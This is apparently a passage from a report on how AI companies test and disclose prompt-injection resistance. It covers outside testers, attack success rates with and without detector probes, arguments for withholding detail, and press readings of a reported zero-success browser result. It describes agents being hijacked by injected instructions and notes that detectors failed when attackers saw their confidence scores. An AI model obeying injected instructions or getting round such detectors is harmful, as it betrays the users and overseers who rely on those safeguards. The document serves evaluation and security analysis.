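A few firms that work with the developers did much of the outside testing reported in these documents. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan created its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan also built the Shade attacker that Anthropic uses, and tested Muse Spark 1.1 for Meta before its release. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs evaluation, in which no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode.

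Readers have reason for caution because a company that commissions a test can influence which models and safeguards the tester includes and decide how prominently to present the results. But the published figures don't look like simple self-promotion. In Meta's report, Opus 4.8 matches or beats Muse Spark 1.1 on every injection test. Anthropic published a 90.93% attack success rate for Opus 5 without its probe.

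Attacks on Opus 4.8 also succeeded more often in Anthropic's tests than in Meta's. In Anthropic's July coding test, 7.03% of attempts succeeded without a probe, compared with 1.5% of single attempts in Meta's test on real projects. The most likely explanation is that Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. A developer that keeps attacking its own models will find weaknesses that a competitor's general test misses, so its own figures can show higher attack success rates.

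An outside tester doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as Gray Swan's mislabelled reasoning settings showed.

Limited access also restricts outside testing. Anthropic says it requires testers to leave its blocking classifiers on because its models are becoming more capable. This makes misuse of the access less likely, but the public must rely on Anthropic for any figure on how well the newest model resists injections on its own.

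### Reasons for holding back detail

The companies' main argument for secrecy is that details help attackers. Meta declines to describe all its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse "in order to avoid disclosure that would weaken its protections". When Anthropic asked a Claude model to check the alignment section of the September card for omissions, it gave three reasons for withholding information. It did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish unsubstantiated claims.

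The same reasoning applies to injection, though neither statement is about it. Someone who knew a probe's exact threshold, or had a collection of injections that still worked, could evade the defences more easily. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers the detectors' confidence scores, and most of the detectors failed. Even a breakdown by type of agent carries some risk, since it shows attackers which products are weakest. Anthropic and Meta publish such breakdowns anyway, and customers could hardly choose safeguards without them.

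The argument is much weaker for the figures most often missing. A confidence interval, or a false alarm rate averaged over millions of harmless tool results, gives an attacker almost no help in writing an injection. Anthropic has already published false alarm and miss rates for auto mode's action classifier, and apparently didn't think this endangered users. Fear of attackers is therefore a poor explanation for why the input probe has no published false alarm rate. Competition or the difficulty of labelling enough real traffic seems more plausible, although this is a guess.

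### How the companies word the remaining risk

When Anthropic announced improved browser safeguards in late 2025, it warned that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk and did not mean the problem was solved, as paraphrased in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It gave this warning even though the test used an adaptive attacker that combined several known techniques. Anthropic also wrote in the announcement that human security researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. Rates measured with an automated attacker may therefore understate how often a skilled person would succeed.

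By 2026, the attack success rates Anthropic measured had fallen in several tests, and the company was advising users to review high-stakes changes by hand. This advice is more useful to customers than a general warning because it identifies where Anthropic would not rely on its own safeguards, but it also gives users part of the work. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so the advice will probably work only if customers keep the number of reviews small.

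Meta calls injection through documentation "an open problem for coding agents" and considers its model's own resistance insufficient in agents. It advises developers who build on the model to restrict which tools an agent can use, isolate its workspace and filter outgoing traffic. Meta promises example configurations that demonstrate these measures. It rates the risk as substantially lower for an application without tools or access to files.

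OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It has since warned, in a September 9 update to the GPT-6 Astra system card, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning concerns tests of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, but it applies equally to an injection test in which no attack succeeded. Google DeepMind does not claim that its training will stop every adaptive attack, according to SecurityWeek.

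### Press readings of the July zero

In the most widely noticed injection result of 2026, Anthropic reported in its July system card for Opus 5 that no attack had succeeded against the model in 129 browser environments with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called injection "the biggest security flaw haunting AI agents" and contrasted the result with OpenAI's doubts that anyone would fully solve the problem. Schneier (2026) used a more modest title, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

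Opus 5 obeyed 3.70% of the attacks on its own and none with auto mode's detectors running. Mythos 5 was far easier to hijack without safeguards but also obeyed none with auto mode, which suggests that the detectors deserve much of the credit The Decoder's headline gives to the model. A customer who runs Opus 5 in other software, without those detectors, shouldn't expect the same result.

The result is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 2% in new environments, above the 1% Anthropic had called meaningful a few months earlier.

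The zero also applied only to browsers. In the same card, attacks still succeeded in four of 40 coding scenarios with the input probe on. The Decoder's article also includes a result that fits poorly with its headline. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which doesn't cover browsers and ran without injection detectors, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

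In August 2026, an outside researcher reported successful attacks against a configuration whose measured attack success rate had been zero. Even one genuine success shows that the true rate is above zero, but the researcher's samples were too small to establish how far above. In Anthropic's own browser test that September, one attack succeeded with auto mode on, against Fable 5.
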